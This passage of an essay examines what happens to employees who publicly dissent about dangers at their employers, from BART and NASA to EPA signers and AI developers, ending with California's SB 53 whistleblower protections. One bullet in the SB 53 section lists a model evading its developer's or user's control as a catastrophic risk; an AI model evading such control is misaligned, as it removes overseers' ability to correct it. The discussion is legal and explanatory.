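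The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had answered an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar on 31 August without mentioning the two employees' warnings, Constantin reports. Casar's office called that answer "insufficient". The signers of the October letter could not compel a better answer. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

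California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, blamed a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI had earlier called the breach a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

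The two employees' emails could matter a great deal to this case because they would help show what executives knew before July. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted on the day the emails came to light that they would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. However, one exchange is weak evidence about a whole company's culture. If the case goes forward, the state can seek the rest of the correspondence, including any warnings that executives acted on. The suit is about the breach, though, and may never address the reasons for the three dismissals.

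## What happens to the careers and lives of public dissenters

Most employees who report wrongdoing at work say they suffered no retaliation. But those who expose something serious enough to threaten their company usually lose their jobs or responsibilities. Scientists who publicly criticise their employer's main product probably face a risk closer to that of the second group.

### Why estimates of retaliation differ

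One of the bleakest estimates comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found 27 frauds that an employee had exposed. Ten of these employees hid their identity. In 14 of the other 17 cases (82 percent), the employee was fired, quit under duress or had to accept significantly different duties. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), says the whistleblowers "alleged" this treatment, so the figure may rest partly on their own word. Five of the 17 cases also involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether those employees had lost their jobs for complaining or had complained because they lost their jobs.

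Exposing a fraud harmed some careers but not others. None of the 17 journalists who broke fraud stories moved to a worse job within a year, compared with 12 percent of similar colleagues. Auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, did worse. Half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of those who audited fraudulent companies but revealed nothing. The harm seems to come from depending on the company for income.

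Surveys of ordinary workers find much less retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey of US workers, summarised by the CFA Institute, 65 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing reported it, and 22 percent of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. Marcia Miceli and her colleagues surveyed 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit, and 37 percent had reported some wrongdoing in the past year, according to CFO. According to INFORMS, which published the study, the retaliation employees described included poor performance appraisals (15 percent), closer scrutiny by managers (14 percent) and verbal harassment (12 percent), all milder than dismissal.

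These results are compatible because the studies cover different groups of people. Suppose 1,000 employees each report a concern in a year. In 980 cases the matter stays inside the company, and 200 of those employees suffer some retaliation. The other 20 employees end up in the newspapers, and 16 of them lose their jobs. A survey of all 1,000 would show a retaliation rate of about 22 percent, while a study of the newspaper cases would show 80 percent.

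The cases that reach the newspapers also tend to be more serious. In another of Miceli's surveys, according to an article on vLex, retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, or when the wrongdoing harmed the public. Both conditions often apply when the wrongdoing involves a dangerous product.

Estimates of harm to whistleblowers also depend on how researchers find their subjects. In Down To Earth's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, a researcher describes a study of 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and stayed silent, drawn from nearly 1,000 callers to a support line that a magazine had advertised. People whose complaints went smoothly had less reason to call, so such a sample probably overstates the usual harm. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, treated the belief that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation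 as something to test, and warned that scholars in separate fields were helping to perpetuate myths.

Bias also exists in the other direction. Dyck and colleagues note that employees who expected the worst consequences probably kept quiet, so those who spoke may have had less to lose than a typical colleague. The same bias applies to surveys. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* describes a newer poll of more than 1,000 US workers, in which a third said they would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. A law firm commissioned the poll, which measured what people expected rather than what happened to them.

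### How often legal complaints succeed

Employees who complain of retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as Gulden and Burch did against ExxonMobil, rarely win. They complain first to OSHA and can then appeal within the Labor Department. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, by the legal scholar Richard Moberly, examines more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at OSHA and 6.5 percent of appeals. The D&O Diary reports that 361 of the study's 470 initial complaints reached a decision, so about 13 employees won at OSHA.

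The rate did not improve in the following years. By May 2011, OSHA had found merit in 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211 (Center for Public Integrity, 2011). Lawyers who defend companies say employees lose because their complaints are weak (Center for Public Integrity, 2010).

Moberly gave a different explanation to a congressional subcommittee, in testimony quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008). He said officials concentrated on whether the employee had reported the right kind of misconduct to the right person, worked for the right kind of company, and complained within 90 days, the deadline at the time. Labor Department judges found that more than 95 percent of cases failed at least one of these tests. When OSHA did consider why a company had punished someone, employers won almost 90 percent of the time, according to Compliance Week. Moberly took this as a sign that OSHA was not holding employers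 to their legal burden of proof.

Moberly and the defence lawyers may partly be describing the same cases, because a well-supported complaint about a danger is still legally weak if the statute covers only fraud against shareholders.

The win rates also leave out settlements. Some of the 109 complaints in Moberly's sample that never reached a decision may have ended with a payment. But a case can take years even for someone with strong evidence, as it did for Gulden and Burch.

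### Three engineers at BART

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway serving San Francisco and its neighbours, was designed to run trains at 80 miles an hour under automatic control. Westinghouse won the contract for the control system in 1967, and a consortium of three engineering firms supervised the project. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, thought nobody was equipped to check Westinghouse's work. He wrote five memos to his superiors, starting in April 1969. He predicted in one that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average once the whole railway was running.

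Holger Hjortsvang's managers did not respond significantly to his memos. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, also wrote memos and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained about careless testing and about opening dates he considered unrealistic. Unger tells the story in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, using letters, memos and press reports.

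In November 1971 the three engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix circulated a report to the board and later told the press. At a public meeting in February 1972, a consulting engineer presented the criticisms, the contractors defended their work, and the board voted ten to two to back management. BART's managers then worked out who had gone to Helix. In early March they told the three to resign or be fired. All three refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang said that the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

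Events soon supported the engineers. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a faulty transistor caused a train to speed up when it should have slowed down. The train overran the Fremont station and injured several people. A panel of engineers appointed by the state senate then confirmed that the control system was below standard.

Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help before the dismissals. Its local chapter investigated, and the society sent a report to the state senate, which led to an official inquiry that ignored what had happened to the three men. In November some of the society's own officers, including the president who had begun its investigation, accused the chapter of breaking a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and praised the chapter. But the society soon dropped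 the case, apparently because members who worked for the consortium pressured it, as Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* recounts.

The engineers sued for $885,000. A larger society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), took an interest after Unger described the case in one of its newsletters in 1973. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a legal argument submitted by someone who is not a party to the case. It argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten duty to protect the public, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for carrying out that duty breaks the contract. The IEEE took no position on the facts of the case.

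The court never ruled on the argument. Shortly after the IEEE filed its brief, BART offered the three engineers a settlement, reportedly $75,000, less than a tenth of what they had asked for. They accepted, partly because they were short of money and partly because they might lose. They had damaged their case by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. Lawyers used the brief's reasoning in later cases, but the engineers had already lost their jobs by the time it was filed.

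The three BART engineers took one to two years to re-establish their careers. Blankenzee said that BART officials had told prospective employers he was a troublemaker. In 1978 the three shared an IEEE award, receiving $750 each, and the institute created a procedure for helping members who suffer for following its ethics code. Looking back, the engineers felt that they could not have justified acting differently.

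Unger clearly sympathizes with the engineers, and BART refused to explain itself to him, so management's reasons are hard to judge. The engineers had spent years using the normal channels before they went to Helix, who sat on the board responsible for the railway. BART might still have argued that they had gone around their superiors and then lied about it.

### Whether numbers protect

Public dissent can involve many more people than the three BART had to identify. On 30 June 2025 about 270 current and former employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a "Declaration of Dissent", according to Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). They signed as private citizens and accused the agency's leaders of abandoning public health protections and politicising science.

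Three days later, the EPA put 144 employees on leave and opened an investigation. MS NOW's *EPA scrambles to punish staffers who signed onto anti-Trump 'dissent' statement* quotes the agency as saying it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda. Common Dreams' *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026) reports that an EPA lawyer had advised against retaliation the day before the employees were put on leave. That report is sympathetic to the signers and relies on emails the agency had to release.

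The EPA fired about 15 of the dissent letter's signers that October, purportedly because their roles were "public-facing" (Government Executive, *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB*, 2025). That is roughly a tenth of those it had put on leave. Many others faced suspension (Bogardus, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*, 2026).

Seven of those fired were still in their one-year probationary period, when federal employees have fewer job protections. Seven former employees sued in July 2026. *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026) reports their claim that the agency chose them because they were easier to remove. If they are right, having many fellow signers mostly helped people who were already hard to dismiss. The claim is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how many of the other signers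 were on probation.

Employees of other agencies signed similar letters that year, with different results. At the National Institutes of Health, most signers suffered no consequences, although one spent about six months on paid leave. NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined nobody. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months before reinstating them. This comparison, published by YubaNet, comes from PEER, a group that represents some of the fired EPA staff and has an interest in making the EPA look exceptional.

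All these agencies answered to the same president, so much of the difference probably came from their own leaders. A long list of names did not stop the EPA from acting, but it may have limited the number of people it fired, since losing all 144 would have disrupted more of its work. The OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in 2023 had more power because they were nearly the whole company. The share of the staff who object and how hard they are to replace probably matter more than the length of the list.

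The signers also had protections that employees of private companies lack. Six who appealed in December 2025 argued that the EPA had violated their constitutional right to free speech (Bloomberg Government, *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB*, 2025). That right restricts the government, so a researcher fired by a private AI developer generally cannot rely on it. The EPA staff also had a union, but the agency ended the union's contract. The union sued in September 2026, claiming that the EPA had done this partly to make the signers easier to discipline (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, 2026).

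### Where dissenters ended up

The best-known dissenters from the earlier cases had very different careers afterwards.

| Dissenter | Immediate result | Later work | Later reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | Left Los Alamos under orders not to say why | Medical physics in London | Shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 |
| Victor DeNoble | Legal threats after he published without permission | Already had a job at a drug company | Testified to Congress and in the federal case the industry lost |
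| Jeffrey Wigand | A lawsuit and a campaign against his character | School teaching, then lectures and consulting | Hero of the 1999 film *The Insider* |
| Allan McDonald | Lost much of his responsibility until Congress intervened | Vice president in charge of redesigning the joint | Vindicated by the official inquiry |
| Roger Boisjoly | Lost much of his responsibility, and some colleagues shunned him | Medical leave, then lectures on ethics | Vindicated by the official inquiry |
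| Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch | ExxonMobil dismissed them | Still in litigation four years later | OSHA found in their favour, but no court had decided |
| Curtis Ewbank | Resigned when Boeing rejected his proposal | Returned to Boeing three years later | Congressional investigators took up his concerns |
| Ed Pierson | Retired early, and Boeing's board did not reply to him | Testified to Congress | A later accident made his general fear look reasonable |
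| Michael Peck | Lost his appeal | Instructor at the same agency | Experts still disagreed about his argument |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Risked most of his family's wealth | Co-wrote the "Right to Warn" letter | Known for helping to expose OpenAI's exit terms |

Public dissenters seldom got their old careers back, even when they were admired. Rotblat and Wigand became famous for leaving their fields and did not return to them. McDonald is the clearest example of a dissenter who rose at the company he had embarrassed, but Congress had to threaten the company before it promoted him.

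The table also over-represents people whom later events supported. An engineer who warns of a disaster that never happens may lose his job, much as Boisjoly lost his career, with no inquiry to vindicate him and no audience for lectures. Peck's case is the closest to this in the table, but he kept a job at the agency whose decision he had challenged.

### Finding work, paying lawyers and staying well

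Blacklisting is hard to prove because employers rarely explain why they turned someone down. Some of the drug-industry whistleblowers suspected they had been blacklisted, and many in the fraud study reported having to change industries, and often towns, to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would never work in corporate America again. Employers may be wary of a person known for accusing his bosses even if they never hear from his old employer. The problem is greater in fields with few employers, although two signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter found work at Anthropic.

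Legal costs can pressure people to settle, as they did the BART engineers. The strain can also affect families and health, as it did for Wigand and Boisjoly. *Whistleblowers* (Alford, 2016) describes such harm at length. But these accounts do not show how much of the suffering came from speaking out. Boisjoly, for example, had also watched seven people die in an accident he had tried to prevent. Comparing whistleblowers with colleagues who saw the same danger and said nothing would give a better estimate.

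A few whistleblowers became rich, including three in the fraud study who received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million under the False Claims Act after cases lasting five to ten years. It was hard to make money in other ways. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried betting on a fall in its share price and offering his information to an investor, lawyers, newspapers and the government, but got only one small consulting contract.

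## Conditions under which employed experts disagree openly

Public dissent often ends careers, but in some organisations experts have disagreed openly and kept their jobs. An objector hopes to say what is wrong, be heard by someone with power over the decision, and see the decision change. One often happens without the next. In 2003, Rodney Rocha of NASA wrote an email saying the agency was wrong to refuse to get pictures of Columbia's wing, but he never sent it. Leo Szilard petitioned Truman over the use of the atomic bomb, but Stimson's office filed the petition before Truman could read it. Ralph Bard raised a similar objection with Truman in person, but the bombing went ahead.

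Openness is better measured by whether people with doubts state them, and whether the person who decides hears them in full, than by how often objectors win. A manager can listen carefully and still conclude that the objector is mistaken, as the NRC may have done with Michael Peck.

### The cases side by side

The table shows whether each of the seven conditions held in the cases outside AI. "Partial" means the condition held only inside the organisation, only on paper or only for some of the people involved. "Unclear" means the public record has no information about the condition.

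| Case | Permission to speak | Secure livelihood | Independent recipient | Access to evidence | Company of others | Outside backing | Burden of proof on those proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago physicists, 1945 | partial | partial | absent | partial | present | absent | absent |
| Exxon climate researchers, from 1989 | partial | partial | absent | present | absent | partial | absent |
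| DeNoble and Mele, 1984 to 1993 | absent | present | absent | partial | partial | absent | absent |
| DeNoble and Mele, from April 1994 | present | present | present | present | partial | present | absent |
| Merck scientists, 2000 to 2004 | partial | unclear | present | present | partial | partial | partial |
| Thiokol engineers, January 1986 | partial | absent | absent | partial | present | absent | absent |
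| NASA shuttle engineers, 2009 | present | partial | present | present | present | unclear | present |
| Boeing engineers, 2014 to 2018 | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | absent | partial |
| Millstone before the 1996 order | partial | absent | partial | present | partial | partial | partial |
| Millstone, 1997 to 1998 | present | partial | present | present | present | present | present |

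These grades are judgements, and a reader who knows the cases could fairly move several by a step. Knowing how each case ended may also make a grader too ready to find a condition missing where things went badly. Still, no single condition seems to be enough for open disagreement. Exxon's and Merck's scientists had good evidence that others could check, but none of them is known to have objected in public at the time.

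### What gets experts to speak

DeNoble's case is the closest thing to a test of whether an employer's permission affects open disagreement. For ten years after Philip Morris closed his laboratory, he had other work, a colleague who agreed with him and a finding he wanted to publish, but his secrecy agreement kept his main paper out of print. Two weeks after the company agreed to release him from it, he testified to Congress.

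He also gained outside backing that spring, and this led to the permission. Philip Morris released him after members of Congress asked it to. Permission also makes little difference to people who don't want to object. Exxon let its climate researchers publish their projections, but no researcher there is known to have used that freedom to contradict the chief executive.

The Exxon case is weaker evidence about the effect of livelihood than it may seem. Martin Hoffert, who had worked with Exxon's modellers from a university post, defended their early findings in 2015, while two former employees would not comment. But Hoffert was retired by then, and the company's campaign of doubt was a quarter of a century old. He had evidently not spoken out when it would have mattered most, even though a university paid his salary. The fraud study's comparison of professions is more convincing, because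 auditors who exposed a client often lost its business, while journalists who exposed the same kind of fraud did not suffer for it.

Of the conditions that help experts disagree openly, having others who also disagree has the best experimental support. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a male college student sat in a group of seven to nine whose other members were secretly following instructions. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People working alone make mistakes on this task less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students tested in these groups gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

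In another version, one other person in the room gave the right answers, and students made only a quarter as many errors. Hearing anybody disagree apparently made it easier to disagree, even if that person was also wrong. When the other dissenter chose a line even further off than the majority's, students still made errors only 9 percent of the time.

In some experiments, Asch also removed the ally after six rounds. Some of the benefit lasted if the ally left the room for an appointment, but if he joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Thiokol's engineers similarly saw Robert Lund, their vice president, change sides on the night before the Challenger launch, and none of them spoke when NASA asked for objections. They also had a customer and their own superiors to think about, so group pressure is at most part of the explanation.

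The main finding has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran a similar experiment on 202 people in Bern, most of them students, each with five confederates, and found an error rate of 33 percent. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25 percent. They did not test the effect of an ally, so the evidence for that effect still comes from older work. Their subjects were strangers to one another, and their jobs did not depend on their answers.

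Real technical disputes are harder than matching lines, which may increase conformity. Franzen and Mader cite an earlier experiment with 90 participants in which rewards for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer but is unsure what it is has good reason to follow the others. The data on O-rings and temperature were similarly unclear.

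A chemist with doubts at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory could see from the dozens of names on Szilard's petition that others shared them. Scientists at Los Alamos could not, because the petition never circulated there.

The way team members treat one another can also make it easier to speak up. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, introduced the term *team psychological safety* for the members' shared belief that their team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking". A surgical team has it if its members believe that a nurse can ask a surgeon to count the sponges again without being humiliated. Edmondson studied 51 work teams in a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing mistakes.

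Psychological safety is different from team closeness. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the study, notes that cohesiveness can suppress disagreement. The study covered a single company, and the link could run partly the other way, since a team that has discussed its mistakes without harm will come to feel safer. Psychological safety also mainly concerns how colleagues and the team's leader will react. DeNoble and Mele evidently trusted each other, but Philip Morris still closed their laboratory.

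### What gets an objection heard

Before October 1996, employees at the Millstone nuclear plant had a law against retaliation and a regulator to complain to. That month, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the company to add outside consultants. According to an NRC briefing, the consultants discussed the plant's progress with the company and the agency in about a dozen public meetings near the plant. In the following year, employees took twice as many concerns to the company. By late 1998, according to William Travers of the NRC, allegations to the agency had dropped substantially over four or five months, and most of the remaining ones were unimportant for safety.

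The consultants were only partly responsible for the improvement at Millstone. The owner also reformed how it handled complaints and punishments and, most importantly, its reactors were shut. Repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), and managers had a new reason to take complaints seriously because they could not restart a reactor until their staff felt able to complain. The company's own earlier reviews had changed little, and the consultants probably helped by making it hard for managers to claim progress they had not made.

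Some of the arrangements lasted. The commissioners ended the order in January 1999 on condition that the consultants kept reviewing the plant, according to a later NRC briefing. An executive of Dominion Energy, which by then owned Millstone, told The Day (2021) that the plant still had an employee concerns programme and that staff could go directly to the NRC. This is the owner's account, and it doesn't show how freely staff use either option.

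*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) bears on whether reports made inside a company do any good when no regulator is watching. It analyses nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from a firm that runs such reporting systems. An earlier summary of the work, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), compares companies whose use of these systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a typical company and one that uses its system more than five in six companies do. Over the next three years, the companies with greater use had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

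Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, these companies would have had more. Stubben and Welch think the reports let managers deal with problems early. But companies that used their reporting systems actively also tended to be more profitable and better governed, and good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a high number of complaints is a good sign, as the NRC's staff took it to be at Millstone, than that a hotline prevents lawsuits.

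An outside body that can hear experts' doubts is useful only if they go to it. Merck's scientists could have taken their doubts about Vioxx to the FDA, which was independent of the company and had power over the drug's label, but none is known to have done so.

Ed Pierson took his concerns about Boeing's 737 factory to the FAA. The agency interviewed him only after he had testified to a House committee, although his evidence had not changed. By then the MAX was notorious, which must have made members of Congress keener to help him. Their backing got him the interview, but it came too late to affect Boeing's decision to keep raising production in 2018, which he had opposed.

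### What changes the decision

In early 2009, NASA had to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery in circumstances that resembled those before the Challenger launch in several ways. A part had behaved unexpectedly on an earlier flight, the engineers' data were incomplete, and a delay would upset the schedule. Late in a long meeting, the managers paused the discussion so that people could confer privately, and this time the launch did not go ahead.

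*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in a NASA magazine, describes how a fragment broke off a valve that regulated the flow of hydrogen on the shuttle Endeavour in November 2008. Engineers did not know why it had broken off, or whether a loose fragment could puncture a pipe on the next flight. NASA held a first review on 3 February and a second on 20 February. The shuttle programme recommended accepting the risk and flying, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009). Several people came to the second review intending to record their dissent.

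The second review lasted nearly 14 hours, with more than a hundred people in the room. An engineer, Gene Grush, learned by phone during the meeting that one of the test sites had used fragments of the wrong hardness, and he stood up and said so. Near the end, Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, described how a delay would affect the schedule, which a few attendees took as pressure to approve the launch. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and asked each for its position. The engineering and safety organisations said they did not have an adequate case for flying. Harwood (2009), in *Shuttle launch put on hold*, reported that evening that managers had not reached a consensus and had set no launch date.

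The burden of proof made the difference. Inconclusive data had been a reason to launch Challenger, but in 2009 they were a reason to wait, because the people who wanted to fly had to show that the valve was safe enough. The engineers could therefore justify a delay by truthfully saying that they didn't know how likely a failure was.

Engineers then found a way to detect small cracks in the valves without polishing them, a step that would have made them unfit to fly. Other work suggested that any crack too small to detect would not grow to the point of failure in a single flight. With this better evidence, everyone at the third review, on 6 March, agreed to launch. Boisjoly, by contrast, had never got the data he wanted on the O-rings. Access to evidence, often thought of as helping objectors, also let those of 2009 change their minds.

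Other conditions had changed since Challenger besides the rules NASA wrote after Columbia. The engineers in 2009 had weeks to run tests, whereas Thiokol's had an evening. The 2009 engineers also met face to face, and NASA had lost a crew six years before. Kohut and Cohen were writing about a success for the agency's own staff, so they had little reason to look for people who had kept quiet.

The improvement did not reach every part of NASA. Investigators of the 2024 Starliner flight drew on 66 interviews about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. Some of those involved felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show that it was safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigators also found that optimistic presentations had discouraged dissent. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw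 many of the same difficulties that he, Edmondson and a colleague had found when they studied Columbia. Yet the astronauts came home on a different spacecraft, as the doubters wanted. An organisation can reach a cautious decision even where objecting is miserable, but it would be unwise to rely on people being willing to object every time.

### Objections to the comparison

Most of these cases are known because something went badly wrong. If many organisations without an independent recipient or outside backing never had a disaster, the table would exaggerate how much those conditions matter. Comparing one organisation before and after a change avoids part of this problem, but the NRC intervened at Millstone when relations there were at their worst and were likely to improve somewhat anyway. The 2009 launch and the lawsuit data are useful because nobody selected them because they ended badly.

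Dissenters can also be wrong. Charles Camarda said that flying astronauts on Artemis II with its heat shield was "playing Russian roulette", but the capsule returned safely in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). One safe landing does not prove him wrong, though it hardly supports him. According to TechSpot, Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts, became less worried after seeing how closely NASA's model matched the flight data and laboratory tests. Camarda thought the same model was too simple. A good hearing may therefore change an objector's mind without changing the decision. If Asch's students are any guide, even a mistaken objector may make it easier for someone with a better objection to speak.

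Six of the seven conditions do not require anyone to stop work. NASA launched Discovery in 2006 over the recorded objections of two senior officials, and reactors keep running while the NRC considers a differing opinion. These six conditions therefore do not raise the most practical worry about open disagreement, which is that an organisation that stops for every objection will never decide anything. If a company's engineers raised 20 serious concerns a year and each one halted work for a month, the work would never resume.

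Only the burden of proof can hold up the work, so an organisation needs to limit where it applies. It makes sense to apply it to irreversible decisions that could kill people. The valve problem delayed Discovery's launch from 19 February to 11 March, which was minor compared with losing a crew. Whoever imposes the burden must also say how much evidence is enough, because nobody can prove that a shuttle will not fail, just as Lund could not prove that a booster would. In 2009 the reviewers accepted a case that covered one flight with inspected valves, a standard engineers could meet.

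### Disagreement over strategy

Objecting to a strategy requires the same conditions as reporting a defect, but some of those conditions are much harder to provide. An engineer can check a valve by X-raying it, but a scientist who thinks an oil company should sell less oil has to rely on forecasts and on a judgment about how to weigh future harm against present cost. More data may not change either side's mind, so access to evidence helps this scientist less than it helped NASA's engineers.

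Support from others probably matters more, since no measurement will prove a lone objector right. Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five questions about Swiss politics after the confederates had answered. When the confederates favored more power for trade unions, 72 percent of subjects did too, compared with 29 percent when the confederates did not. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. They also cite an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi in which 38 percent of people changed their opinion on a local issue after a group discussion, compared with 8 percent of those who only read information that contradicted it. That experiment had 58 participants, and some of them may have been persuaded by a good argument. Still, a strategy meeting is a poor way to find out what the others think if everyone senior has already agreed.

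An objection to a lawful strategy has to reach people who can change it, such as a board, the owners or a legislature. A regulator usually checks whether a product meets the rules, and a safety office can reject a shuttle valve but cannot cancel the shuttle program. The hotlines that Stubben and Welch studied take reports of theft, harassment and false accounts. The atomic scientists failed to persuade the Army in 1945 but did better with Congress the next year, when the question was who should control atomic energy. Permission to object must also cover lawful decisions, as it does in the NRC's procedure for differing opinions.

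The burden of proof is the hardest to apply, because stopping also has risks and drawbacks. If Exxon had needed to show that burning oil was safe before selling any more, people would have needed another way to heat their homes. A rule that covered only new projects would be more practical, and legislatures have made such rules for new drugs and nuclear plants. A company will rarely impose one on its own strategy, because it would restrain the same managers who would have to write it.

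## Which of these conditions exist at AI developers

By December 2026, employees of the largest AI developers had several protections that did not exist when thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. California had passed a whistleblower law covering them, OpenAI had published its rules on raising concerns, and Anthropic had given outside evaluators office space and laptops. Most of these arrangements do much more for someone who reports a legal violation or a specific danger than for someone who thinks the company's whole plan is reckless. The arrangements are better documented at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

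### Permission to speak

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers AI safety as well as breaches of law and company rules. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version in January, which forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. Staff can also report concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line". But current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. A researcher may therefore tell her manager that a new model design is dangerous, but could break her contract by telling the public why.

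Anthropic had already taken similar steps, according to The Information. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of the five with a published whistleblowing policy. That year the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded in Berlin to support insiders, asked AI companies to publish theirs, and one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Employees who want to publish research generally need the company's approval. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Google executives blocked a paper on AI risks by the researcher Timnit Gebru after her manager had approved it, and then pushed her out. Google said she had resigned. More recently, anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had held back research on the economic harm AI might do. AI developers publish a good deal of safety research, but Exxon's climate modellers seem to have had at least as much freedom to publish.

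It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company obeys a written ban on retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As with the three researchers dismissed that October, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

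### A secure livelihood

AI safety researchers have better job prospects than Jeffrey Wigand had when he left the tobacco industry. Some can work outside the developers. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It has since hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected of leaking the company's secrets. AIWI followed six technology insiders who spoke out under their own names, and three of them founded organisations. Another of the six, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after raising safety concerns at Tesla but is still unemployed.

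The risk of objecting varies a great deal between colleagues who do the same work. An employee who loses her job normally loses any unvested equity too. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual US visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. An American citizen with several years of vested shares can therefore object more safely than a recent recruit from abroad.

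A dismissed employee may also have signed an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private hearing instead of a court. This can keep colleagues from seeing evidence of retaliation. Little is publicly known about which of the five developers use such clauses.

### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected breach of law, including a breach of the act itself. A large developer breaks the act if, for example, it publishes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or ignores its own published safety framework.

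The act also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only from *covered employees*, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a *catastrophic risk*. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

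- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A covered employee can take such a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. The monthly updates may weaken the common belief that speaking up changes nothing.

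If the developer retaliates, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has the same burden of proof that ExxonMobil failed to meet after dismissing Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch. Nobody enforced the order to reinstate them. Under the California statute reproduced by FindLaw, however, a court can order temporary relief itself, and an appeal does not suspend that relief.

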